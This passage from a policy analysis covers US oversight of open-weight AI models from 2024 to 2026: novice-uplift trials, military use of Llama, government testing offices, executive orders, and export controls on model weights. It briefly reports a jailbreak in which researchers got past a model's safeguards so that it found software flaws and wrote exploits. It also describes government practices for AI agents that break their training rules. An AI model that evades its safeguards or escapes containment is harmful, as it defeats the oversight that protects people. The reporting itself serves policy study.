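A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had, and each would have to work for weeks in a laboratory. A government that wants thresholds based on real performance would have to pay for trials of this size or accept a lot of uncertainty.

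#### Evidence from computer-based tests

Novices gain much more from AI when they only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how people use the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that, on a test of practical problem-solving in virology, expert virologists scored 22% on average and novices with AI scored 28%, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. Novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or did not recognise them. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, said that the models often quickly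 produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

A threshold based on computer tests could therefore give a false alarm about what people can do in a laboratory. But these tests are cheaper and faster than laboratory trials, so officials could use them to decide when a trial is worth the cost.

#### Would newer models do better?

The trial's findings apply to the models of mid-2025, and the researchers who ran it warned against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and had handled poorly written questions less well. They concluded that future trials might find more uplift.

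This is a reason to repeat the trial, but it can't replace a new trial. Better advice may not lead to more success if the remaining difficulty is carrying it out. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by the time of this analysis.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that practical skill is much of an obstacle. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology require only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists may rely too much on people's lack of experience. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be harder, but hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence. Both findings suggest that a university degree is a crude measure of laboratory ability, and that the template's training indicator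 should be based on specific skills.

The delay in publishing the trial also limits its use as an early warning. The researchers finished collecting data on 22 August 2025 and released their paper on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, so much of the warning time had passed before officials could read the results.

### The military use of Llama

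The second case involves a government rather than a lone novice. On 1 November 2024, three months after the NTIA's report, Reuters revealed that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In a June 2024 paper, the researchers described fine-tuning the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions.

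Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But it could do little to enforce the licence once people had downloaded the weights. A few days later, Meta opened Llama to US national-security users (Fortune, 2024), so open weights could also have military benefits for the United States.

#### How much did Llama help?

ChatBIT is clear evidence that Chinese military researchers used American open weights, but weak evidence that they gained much. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

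Cheung (2024) took a more serious view in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, concluding that adaptations like ChatBIT were improving China's defence capabilities. He reported that ChatBIT had beaten Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on measures of translation and summary quality. But a model trained on military dialogue could be expected to beat a general one on military questions, and the comparison does not show that ChatBIT helped anyone fight.

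Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, doubted the tool's value for a different reason. She called the training data "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train most models. The comparison is unfair because fine-tuning a model takes far less data than training it originally did.

It is also unclear which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang identified it as Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. Cheung's account has a similar inconsistency. If the researchers used the first Llama, whose weights leaked, better security at Meta might have mattered more than a rule about publication.

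Cheung also described work at a state aircraft manufacturer, where researchers used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar and improved their simulated results by about 25% to 31%. In another project Cheung described, researchers at a weapons manufacturer studied using language models in combat simulations. These were also research projects, and better simulated results may not carry over to a real aircraft.

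#### Applying the NTIA's scheme

The weapons grid is useless for assessing military use. A national military has many people with doctorates and can get heavily regulated materials, so it belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, where the only entry is "do nothing". The portfolio would need a separate risk case for military use, with its own indicators. The NTIA discussed the risk but did not draw up a risk case for it.

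Officials could follow published research, patents and military purchasing. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends sustained monitoring of public sources to track capabilities and find early signs that the PLA is putting AI into operation. Such sources can be slow, and secret projects might never appear in them. If ChatBIT was based on the model released in February 2023, the public learned of ChatBIT about 20 months after that release.

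Whether ChatBIT crossed the threshold again depends on where officials set it. It did if any military research with American weights is enough, but the evidence from November 2024 fell short if they require confirmed use by the armed forces. Neither threshold measures marginal risk, which depends on what the PLA could have used instead.

In 2023, the PLA had fewer good alternatives to Llama, so withholding it might have caused some delay. By 2025, the PLA had more models to choose from. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools with both foreign and domestic models. Taiwan News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations had mentioned DeepSeek that year. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, DeepSeek was popular partly because China wanted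 to depend less on Western technology.

A better indicator would compare the best American open-weight model with the best Chinese one on tasks that matter to a military. Unless the American model is clearly ahead, the government might achieve more with other measures than by restricting weights, such as export controls on advanced chips. CSET argues that relaxing those controls would help China develop military AI.

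## Who was to do the monitoring, and what was done from 2024 to 2026

Someone had to keep the risk portfolio, test the models and notice when an indicator reached its threshold. As the NTIA admitted, the US government was not equipped to do this in July 2024. Building the capacity was a significant part of the agency's advice, and it asked for:

- audits of the leading closed models;
- criteria for testing models before their developers publish the weights, and publication of the results;
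- research on risks and benefits, both inside the government and by outsiders with grants or computing time;
- the portfolio of risks, indicators and thresholds; and
- expert staff from many fields.

The NTIA addressed nearly all of these recommendations to the federal government as a whole. It mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, the Department of Energy and the Copyright Office as bodies already doing relevant work, but it put no agency in charge of the portfolio and set no deadline or budget. A new administration could therefore let the portfolio lapse without cancelling anything. Model testing had better prospects because an office already existed to do it.

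### The last months of the Biden administration

That office was the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced in 2023 and placed within NIST. On 29 August 2024, a month after the NTIA's report, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These memorandums gave it access to the companies' new models, as The Verge reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. In November, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

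Both companies kept the weights of their best models private, so the agreements suited the NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning. They did little to meet the agency's other request, that someone test models before their weights become public. Meta, the best-known American publisher of weights at the time, was not a party. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not delay a release because of what it found.

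The Commerce Department tried to make some disclosure compulsory. Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 required the government to collect information from the developers of certain dual-use foundation models, including the results of their red-team tests. The NTIA cited this requirement as a significant step towards getting the evidence it wanted. On 9 September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to implement it. A company would have had to report every three months if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, planned to do so within six months, or had a very large computing cluster. BIS would then have asked about the training, the security of the weights and the test results.

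Officials would have learned more from the rule about closed models than about open ones. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model, which is little more than a third of the threshold. Filing a report also would not have delayed a release. But companies would have been required to answer BIS, whereas signing a voluntary agreement is optional.

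BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office, so no company ever had to file a report under it.

### Revocation and a new name

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) notes. This ended the reporting duty and removed the basis for the AI Talent Surge, a federal hiring campaign that the NTIA had praised and wanted the government to continue. Three days later, he signed an order that called for a review of what agencies had done under the old one and for a new AI action plan.

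The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. On 3 June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he promised, as quoted by MeriTalk, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

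Much of the work stayed the same after this change. CAISI remained within NIST and, according to a presentation by NIST (2025), became the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. A year later, CAISI still had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced that process to the Biden administration.

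The range of risks became narrower. The NTIA had asked for research on privacy, law and the effects of AI on people's behaviour, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and it wanted the portfolio to include unlikely risks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's current mission is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NTIA had wanted leading indicators for risks that nobody could yet demonstrate. The two approaches can overlap, since a closed model may demonstrate an ability that open models still lack.

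The office's stated mission also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, whereas the NTIA wanted to compare closed models with open ones. The difference mattered little in 2025 and 2026, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American. But if an American company published the best open-weight model, a comparison by country could miss the risk the NTIA had in mind.

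### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, almost a year after the NTIA's report. The plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models because start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data can use them without depending on a closed-model provider, and because models founded on American values might become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

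The NTIA had made several of the same points, and the plan included its suggestion to support the NAIRR. The plan also assigned the NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models, to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

Under the plan, CAISI was to evaluate leading AI systems for national-security risks, together with their developers and agencies that had the relevant expertise. It was also to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and to study how closely Chinese models followed the Communist Party's positions. This is why CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi covered censorship and hijacking as well as capability. CAISI and other agencies were also to recruit leading AI researchers.

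The Action Plan therefore kept two parts of the NTIA's advice, support for open models and the evaluation of capabilities, but left out the thresholds meant to connect them. CAISI could report that an open-weight model had acquired a dangerous ability, but the plan included no procedure for what to consider next. The President and Congress could still act on such a report, but they would have to start debating the response from scratch after receiving it.

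### The testing office from 2025 to 2026

CAISI did a lot for a small organisation. Besides the evaluations of Chinese models, NIST lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration test AI systems that federal agencies might buy, and a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. It also lists guidance on the statistics of language-model evaluations and a review of how organisations monitor AI after deployment. These projects address the NTIA's request for standard methods. Another part of NIST started a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, so that the developers cannot train models on the answers.

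But the office had little money and unstable leadership. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 in La Nación, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST had since also been acting director.

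The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its 23 July assessment of Kimi K3, done jointly with UK AISI, was among the last evaluations it made public. Officials may still get an early warning from unpublished tests, but hospitals, banks and software companies cannot use it to prepare.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the reporters' specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money.

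By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the change followed an executive order in the autumn of 2026, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The office still issued some guidance. With the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the rules set for them during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The Action Plan had recommended this work, which deals with a danger that the NTIA had largely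 set aside as speculative.

### The June 2026 order on testing

Until the summer of 2026, the government's testing of unreleased models depended on whatever CAISI could arrange with each company. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The work had become more urgent in April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

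The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of the cyber abilities of AI models and determine a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
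3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or publishing a model.

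The classified threshold is the part of the order closest to what the NTIA proposed, but officials were to use the NTIA's thresholds to decide when to consider intervening, whereas the order's threshold identifies models the government would like to examine. The order does not specify what should happen if an examination finds serious risks. Its threshold also covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone. CAISI could still test for biological risks under its own agreements.

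The order also moved authority away from the Commerce Department. The NTIA had pointed to the AI Safety Institute as the government's tester, but the order makes the director of NIST only one of the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult. There is a reasonable case for this, since the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than NIST does and publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers. But outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies or check whether the tests are any good. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

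Another part of the order fits the NTIA's advice better, because it aims to reduce risk without restricting models. The order gave the agencies 30 days to improve the defence of federal networks. It also told them to work with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse that would find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. If closed models can already find flaws that open models will find in six months, defenders can use those months to repair the flaws. The order does not make this connection, since it never mentions open-weight models, although its definition of a covered model does not exclude them.

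### The exemption for open-weight models

The exclusion of open-weight models came two months later. On 4 August 2026, White House officials met AI companies to discuss the finished framework, which the administration had not published. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that there were no plans to publish it, which leaves the public with accounts from anonymous sources.

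Those accounts differ on which models would be exempt. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, described an exemption for Chinese models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, described one for models made by American companies. *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, made no distinction by country. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the government would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests.

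According to Ramkumar's sources, the framework covers only American companies' closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which leaves out every open-weight model, Chinese or American. The accounts are therefore compatible, and Bloomberg and the Journal seem to have each reported half of the same exemption. Its existence is well supported, because three news organisations reported it from people with knowledge of the talks, but its exact wording is unknown.

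#### The reasons

NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reported that the White House had no immediate comment. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to giving an official explanation at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role", and that the framework had to be flexible. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

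Support for American open-source AI may explain why the government exempted American models, but the reasons for exempting Chinese models may be practical. The framework depends on developers offering their models before release, and a Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. The government can also download a Chinese open-weight model as soon as it comes out and test it without permission, as CAISI had been doing.

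Cairncross's argument about speed is weaker, because the framework was already voluntary and based on measured ability, and including open-weight models would not have turned it into a regulatory regime. Rules do become outdated quickly in AI, as the NTIA warned when it discussed size limits.

#### The consequences

The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models, but it means that the administration's new framework will not include tests of American open-weight models before their weights are public, when testing can do most to prevent harm. The NTIA had wanted tests at that point.

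How much this matters depends on the threshold. If it rises with the best models, as the phrase "state-of-the-art" suggests, an open-weight model that is six months behind would never reach it, and the exemption would have no effect until an American company published a model that matched the best closed ones. If the NSA has instead fixed the threshold at the ability of a particular model from the spring of 2026, open-weight models would reach it after the usual lag. The exemption would then free their developers from a test that the government had considered worthwhile for a closed model of the same ability. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which applies. Ramkumar's sources thought that even the companies and the White House might disagree about which models count.

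Companies are also under pressure to take the voluntary test. Executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem was found afterwards, and OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. The exemption therefore spares developers of open-weight models some pressure and delay. This could encourage American companies to publish more weights, which the administration wants, but it could also make open release attractive as a way to avoid scrutiny.

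Some in Washington disagreed with the approach. Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting, asking him to work with Congress on a law making testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They also warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a large say, similar to the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, which would also have burdened his company's open-weight competitors. Other officials were considering restrictions on open-weight models.

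### What exists in December 2026

In September 2026, the administration again relied on the companies when Trump asked the leading ones to police themselves under a voluntary pact. By early November, it had not explained how it would check that they did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had chosen. This is slightly overstated, because CAISI had tested models for two years, but the public could no longer read new results from those tests.

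Congress may change this. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and a bill called the FRONTIER Act was being rewritten in the House. The new version would expand reporting of safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. On 1 December it was still a draft, and the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

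The government's research has also moved towards using AI more than studying its risks. The NTIA had hoped that the Department of Energy would use its supercomputers to study the risks of dual-use models. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for speeding up science with AI, through centres that work on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

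The government decided against some of the NTIA's proposals. Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty, and his officials chose to leave open-weight models out of the new tests. The testing of leading closed models continued through two changes of name. Nobody was told to start the risk portfolio. Neither the Action Plan nor the June 2026 order contains one, and neither sets a threshold for open weights.

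| What the NTIA recommended | What exists in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of leading closed models | Voluntary tests by CAISSI and under the June 2026 order; companies choose their outside auditors | Partly done |
| Information from developers, compulsory where appropriate | No final BIS rule; Trump revoked the order behind it | Compulsory reporting dropped |
| Criteria for testing models before their weights are public | A classified cyber threshold, with open-weight models reportedly exempt | Dropped for open weights |
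| Publication of test results | CAISI published evaluations until the summer of 2026, then stopped | Partly done, then dropped |
| Government research on risks | Work on cyber, biological and chemical risks at CAISSI, which has no broad mandate to study social effects | Partly done |
| Support for outside research | Backing for the NAIRR in the Action Plan; agreements such as the one with OpenMined | Partly done |
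| Measurement of the lag between closed and open models | Comparisons of American and Chinese models by CAISI; regular estimates by Epoch AI and tests by UK AISI | Partly done, largely by others |
| A portfolio of risks, indicators and thresholds | None in the Action Plan or the June 2026 order | Not taken up |
| Expert staff from many fields | A testing office with $10 million a year and no permanent director; more federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists under the June order | Partly done |
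| Measures that reduce harm without restricting models | Stronger network defences and a vulnerability clearinghouse, both ordered in June 2026 | Partly done |
| Support for open models | Encouragement in the Action Plan; exemption from the 2026 tests | Done |

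## Powers to restrict open weights and how they have been used

The government set no threshold for open weights, but it could restrict AI models without one. In 2025 and 2026, it twice used export-control law to restrict models, but only closed ones. The NTIA had mentioned this law as a possible basis for restrictions but had not examined it in detail.

### The NTIA's options for action

In the third step of its plan, the NTIA wanted the government to keep a wide range of measures available. The strictest would stop a developer from offering a model to the public in any form, even through an API. A milder one would ban publishing the weights but let the developer host the model and sell access. The government could also require a licence before release or set rules for structured access.

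Some measures would apply to people other than the developer. The government could order hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or offer them only in certain cases. If open models help people make dangerous objects, it could restrict the physical materials needed to make them. The NTIA also suggested stronger privacy protections and work to make vulnerable systems more resilient. It noted that several enforcement agencies thought their existing powers covered AI, for example their powers over discrimination.

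These measures differ in how much they can achieve once the weights are public:

| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the model, including API access | Keeps the model from the public | Ends the developer's own service, but copies keep running |
| Hosted access only | Keeps the weights private | Has almost no effect |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Can block the first upload | Make copies harder to find |
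| Controls on materials | Work | Work equally well |
| Stronger defences | Give defenders a head start | Still help, but attackers may already have the model |

The NTIA said little about who had the legal authority to take these steps. It wrote that the government might be able to restrict models under existing statutes, "such as the Export Administration Act", or Congress could pass a new law. That example was out of date because Congress had replaced most of the act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The NTIA added that any restriction would need legal and constitutional analysis.

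### How export controls can apply to model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company needs a licence to export certain items to certain destinations. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, and so does releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). If BIS controls a model's weights, a developer may need a licence to share them with a foreign engineer in its California office.

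The regulations do not normally cover published information. Technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion protects scientific exchange. It is also practical, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would achieve little.

Under the exclusion, a developer may need a licence to send model weights to one foreign company but not to post the same weights publicly.

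BIS can narrow the exclusion. It has already done so for some published encryption software and certain files for 3D-printing gun parts, which the regulations still cover. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of models above some level of ability. It would have to be in force before the developer published the weights, and the developer could challenge it in court as a restriction on speech.

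Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious chokepoint, because training a leading model takes large numbers of them and officials can track a shipment of chips more easily than a file.

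The government can also restrict weights through conditions on chip sales. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, cloud companies receiving the chips had to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Such a condition applies before the weights exist, and therefore before anyone can claim to have published them.

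But it would be hard to enforce against open release, because BIS would have to find out which chips a company had used, and by then the weights might be public. Chip controls may give defenders more time, but they slow down every kind of model, so officials can't use them to stop only one dangerous capability.

Closed models are another possible chokepoint, since better protection against theft and distillation would slow any foreign developer that relies on copying them.

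### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they publish. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The NTIA's *Policy Approaches* records the First Amendment arguments in an endnote. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared weights with object code, the form of a program that a machine can run. It argued that weights communicate information to a computer, so people have a protected interest in publishing them. Mozilla noted that courts had treated source code, the form that programmers write, as expressive, and thought a similar argument could apply to weights. For the opposing view, the NTIA cited an article by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, whose title states that there is no general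 First Amendment right to distribute weights.

The main precedents come from the dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export controls that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the controls before they reached a decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

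Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers write source code and read each other's to learn how to solve problems. An automated process produces weights, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers study weights with special tools to learn how models work, and publishing weights is an ordinary way to share research.

Even if courts decide that weights are speech, the reasoning in *Junger* might allow a narrow restriction on a model that helps people make a pathogen. The government would have a much better chance of defending it if it could show what the model does and why a milder measure would fail. The NTIA's monitoring programme would have produced such evidence, so it could have helped in court as well as in policymaking.

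*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove the case for doing so, and the court had to rule promptly.

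A similar system for weights might give an agency 30 days to test a model. The developer could then publish unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it. This would delay harmless models only briefly. But the agency would need good tests ready in advance, and it could not block a release merely because the evidence was unclear. MIRI's rule that a developer publish only when it can be confident the model is safe would be hard to reconcile with such protections.

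### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied export controls to model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule issued on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also created a control on the weights of closed models.

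*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains how the control worked. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and exporters needed a licence for every destination. An exception allowed companies based in the United States and 18 close partners to send weights to most countries if they stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse a licence for exports outside this group that no exception covered. The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on controlled chips, which potentially included most of the world's advanced closed models.

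The rule did not cover published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

#### A moving limit for closed models

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their developers had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train them.

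BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, so if a developer published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less would no longer need a licence. The best open-weight model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could in principle have removed American controls on less powerful closed models by publishing its own model.

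This exclusion resembles the third condition in the NTIA's test of marginal risk and has the same problem, a rising baseline. The rule set no fixed level of danger at which controls would remain.

#### The reasons for the rule

BIS based its account of the risks partly on two government assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security found that AI might make such weapons easier for states and other groups to develop. BIS also recognised that advanced models could bring large economic and social benefits if trustworthy organisations held them under secure conditions.

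These assessments were about what AI might make possible. The rule's threshold was based on the amount of computing rather than on dangerous capabilities. The NTIA had proposed significant evidence of risk as the standard for restricting open weights, and by that standard the case for the rule was weak.

Export controls on closed weights can reasonably require less evidence than a ban on open weights. Developers already keep closed weights secret, so controlling their export takes little away from researchers and small businesses, whereas a ban on open weights would take away much more.

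It may still seem strange to exempt open weights, which anyone can get, from a rule that controls closed ones. In January 2025 the exemption had little practical effect on Meta, the leading American publisher of open weights, because it had trained its largest open-weight model with well under 10²⁶ operations. The problem would have become more serious as open models grew. A developer with a closed model above the limit could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which would have made them available to the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

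#### A withdrawal by press release

BIS never enforced the control on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the many countries outside the group of close partners. These trade and diplomatic objections did not depend on any new finding that closed models were less dangerous than BIS had thought.

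The department did not remove the rule from the regulations. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that BIS was not enforcing it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement, a press release, was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

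In July 2026, the department was still planning a replacement that would formally rescind the old rule, with a target date of 30 September. The National Law Review pointed out that while the old text remained in force, officials could resume enforcing the control on closed weights without writing a new rule.

### The letters to Anthropic

In June 2026, the administration that had declined to enforce the control on closed weights restricted foreign access to two closed models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence.

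Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

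A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

#### What was new about the letters

BIS had formally controlled closed weights, but Anthropic was giving its customers only remote access to the models. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the provider did not transfer its source code or technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over some remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

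The department relied on two provisions. One, in ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The lawyers writing in Mondaq thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual support to concerns about foreign military intelligence, but they knew of no precedent for using the second provision to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

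Even if the courts accept the department's reading, that would not settle the status of open weights. The exclusion for published information did not protect Anthropic because an API is not a publication, but an American developer about to publish weights could argue that the exclusion applies. BIS could send the developer a letter before release, but its legal position would be stronger if it first amended the definition of published information.

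#### Was there evidence of danger?

The June letter came closest of these measures to responding to a specific danger. According to public reports, an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and get it to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* said the call came from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, though its hosts and guest were unsure exactly why the government had acted.

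But the department did not publish the evidence or a threshold that the models had crossed. Outsiders can't judge why these two models needed a licence when other capable models did not, or how effective the new safeguards had to be before Fable 5 could return. The lawyers in Mondaq suggested that BIS identify which technical features make a model worrying and publish a temporary control based on them, so that every developer would know where the limit was. This would be much closer to the NTIA's plan.

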